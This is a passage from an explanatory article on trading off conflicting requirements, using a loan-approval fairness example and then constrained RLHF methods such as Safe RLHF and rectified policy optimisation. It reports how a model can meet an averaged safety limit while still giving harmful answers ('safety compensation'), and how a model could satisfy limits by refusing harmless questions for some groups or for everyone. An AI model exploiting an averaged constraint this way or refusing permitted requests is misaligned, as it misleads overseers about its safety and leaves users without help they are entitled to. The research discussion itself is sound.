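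The main danger is that the top goal leaves no options for the lower goals to affect. If the lender's first goal were to have as few defaults as possible, instead of at most 40, the first stage would approve nobody and later stages could change nothing. A tight limit can have nearly the same effect. With a limit of 31 defaults and the promise ranked second, only the original rule remains, so the gap would be 30 points whether the lender ranked fairness third or left it out.

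*Fair Feature Selection* (2023) combines four fairness measures into one, partly because the last goal in a long ranking could be hard to optimise. In its tests, though, a search that ranked accuracy and fairness in order of priority did better overall than one that looked for every good trade-off between them, even when the comparison gave neither goal priority.

Radiotherapy planners, who balance the dose to a tumour against harm to healthy tissue, use two safeguards that would also help the lender. *Trading robustness* (2025) describes a method whose first phase pursues each goal only up to a clinical target, which leaves room for later goals. Later steps may also worsen earlier results by a set amount. If the lender allowed 42 defaults instead of 40, the gap would fall from 17.1 points to 14.3.

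Staged methods can also be sensitive to small errors. *Lexicographic Optimization* shows that when the stages start with the worst-off group, solving each one only approximately can lead far from the right answer, however small the error. The lender's problem is simple enough to avoid this, since stopping 0.7 defaults short of the limit widens the gap by only one point. Training a large neural network never reaches an exact solution, and there is no guarantee that the error will have such a small effect.

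### Charging for each breach

The lender can instead allow violations of every requirement but penalize them. For example, it could add 1 for each point of gap, 3 for each current approval it withdraws, and w for each expected default above 40. It then picks the rule with the lowest total penalty.

| Requirement that gives way | Total penalty, w = 1 | Total penalty, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 17.1 | 17.1 |
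| At most 40 defaults | 12 | 24 |
| Nobody now approved refused | 32.7 | 32.7 |

At w = 1, the lender exceeds the default limit to reduce the gap, but at w = 2 it stays within the limit and leaves the gap as it is. Closing one point of the gap takes one more loan in B and adds 0.7 defaults, so the lender's choice changes at w = 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Even with a weight of 2 on safety, adding another goal can lead the lender to exceed the default limit. Suppose someone adds a second fairness term, which adds 1 to the total penalty for each point of gap in true positive rates. That gap is 13.2 points if the lender keeps the default limit and 3.1 points if it approves 80 people in each group. The totals become 30.3 and 27.1, so the lender now chooses the second option and accepts 52 defaults, even though nobody chose to give safety less weight.

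*Lexicographic Descent* (2024), a paper on ranked rules for self-driving vehicles, points out that a weighted sum allows trade-offs between priorities except in special cases. The lender's problem is a special case in which a large enough weight would protect the limit, but the designer would have to recalculate it after every change to the objective. It is usually simpler to make the safety requirement a hard limit and keep penalties for the rest.

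### Refusing to deploy

A third option is to treat all the requirements as hard constraints and release nothing when they conflict, as a Seldonian algorithm does when it returns "no solution found". This makes the conflict public and stops an engineer from quietly deciding which requirement to sacrifice.

But the lender's applicants still need decisions on their loans. If the lender refuses to deploy and keeps the original rule, the gap stays at 30 points, when it could have been 17.1 with both other requirements met. If it stops lending, everyone loses. Refusal works best where the existing system is acceptable, or where delay puts pressure on someone who can fix the problem.

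Mittelstadt and his co-authors suggest creating this pressure deliberately. A developer could hold back a model's performance for the group it serves well, so that companies cannot profit from the model until it also works for everyone else. The tactic depends on the company improving the model, but the company could just as easily buy another developer's.

### A harm limit for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between helpfulness and safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. If a single reward covers both helpfulness and safety, a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

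*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Workers rank answers once for each quality, so they don't have to decide which matters more. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer might rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal higher for harmlessness. Workers also label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness ranking. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

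The researchers wanted to maximise average reward subject to C ≤ 0 for every answer. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter, and a Lagrange multiplier on the cost enforces it during training. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small open model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. The method also balanced the two goals better than a fixed ratio did. Researchers still use it as a benchmark, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method's objective the standard one for constrained RLHF.

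Applying the safety limit to the average answer instead of every answer weakens the priority of safety. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second answer is harmful, which they call "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

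Peng and colleagues instead count every negative cost as zero, so an extremely cautious answer can no longer offset a dangerous one. The two answers then cost 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails. Training with this measure reduced the number of unsafe answers. They aim for safety on nearly all prompts, and concede that finding a model safe on every prompt is very hard and may be impossible.

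Other successors have tried most of the variations from fairness research. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the Seldonian approach, because the original method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the trained model generates answers, without changing the model itself, much as a lender adjusts the decisions of a finished model.

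None of this gives group fairness a clear rank. Dai and his co-authors list discrimination among the harms a model must avoid, so a discriminatory answer should have a high cost. But the limit on cost does not compare groups of users. A model could refuse harmless questions from one group more often than from another and still satisfy the limit, because a refusal counts as safe. If a developer also limited the difference in refusal rates, the model could meet both limits by refusing everyone, which is levelling down again. Requiring a minimum rate of helpful answers for each group would rule that out, but the three requirements might then be impossible to meet together, as they were for the lender.
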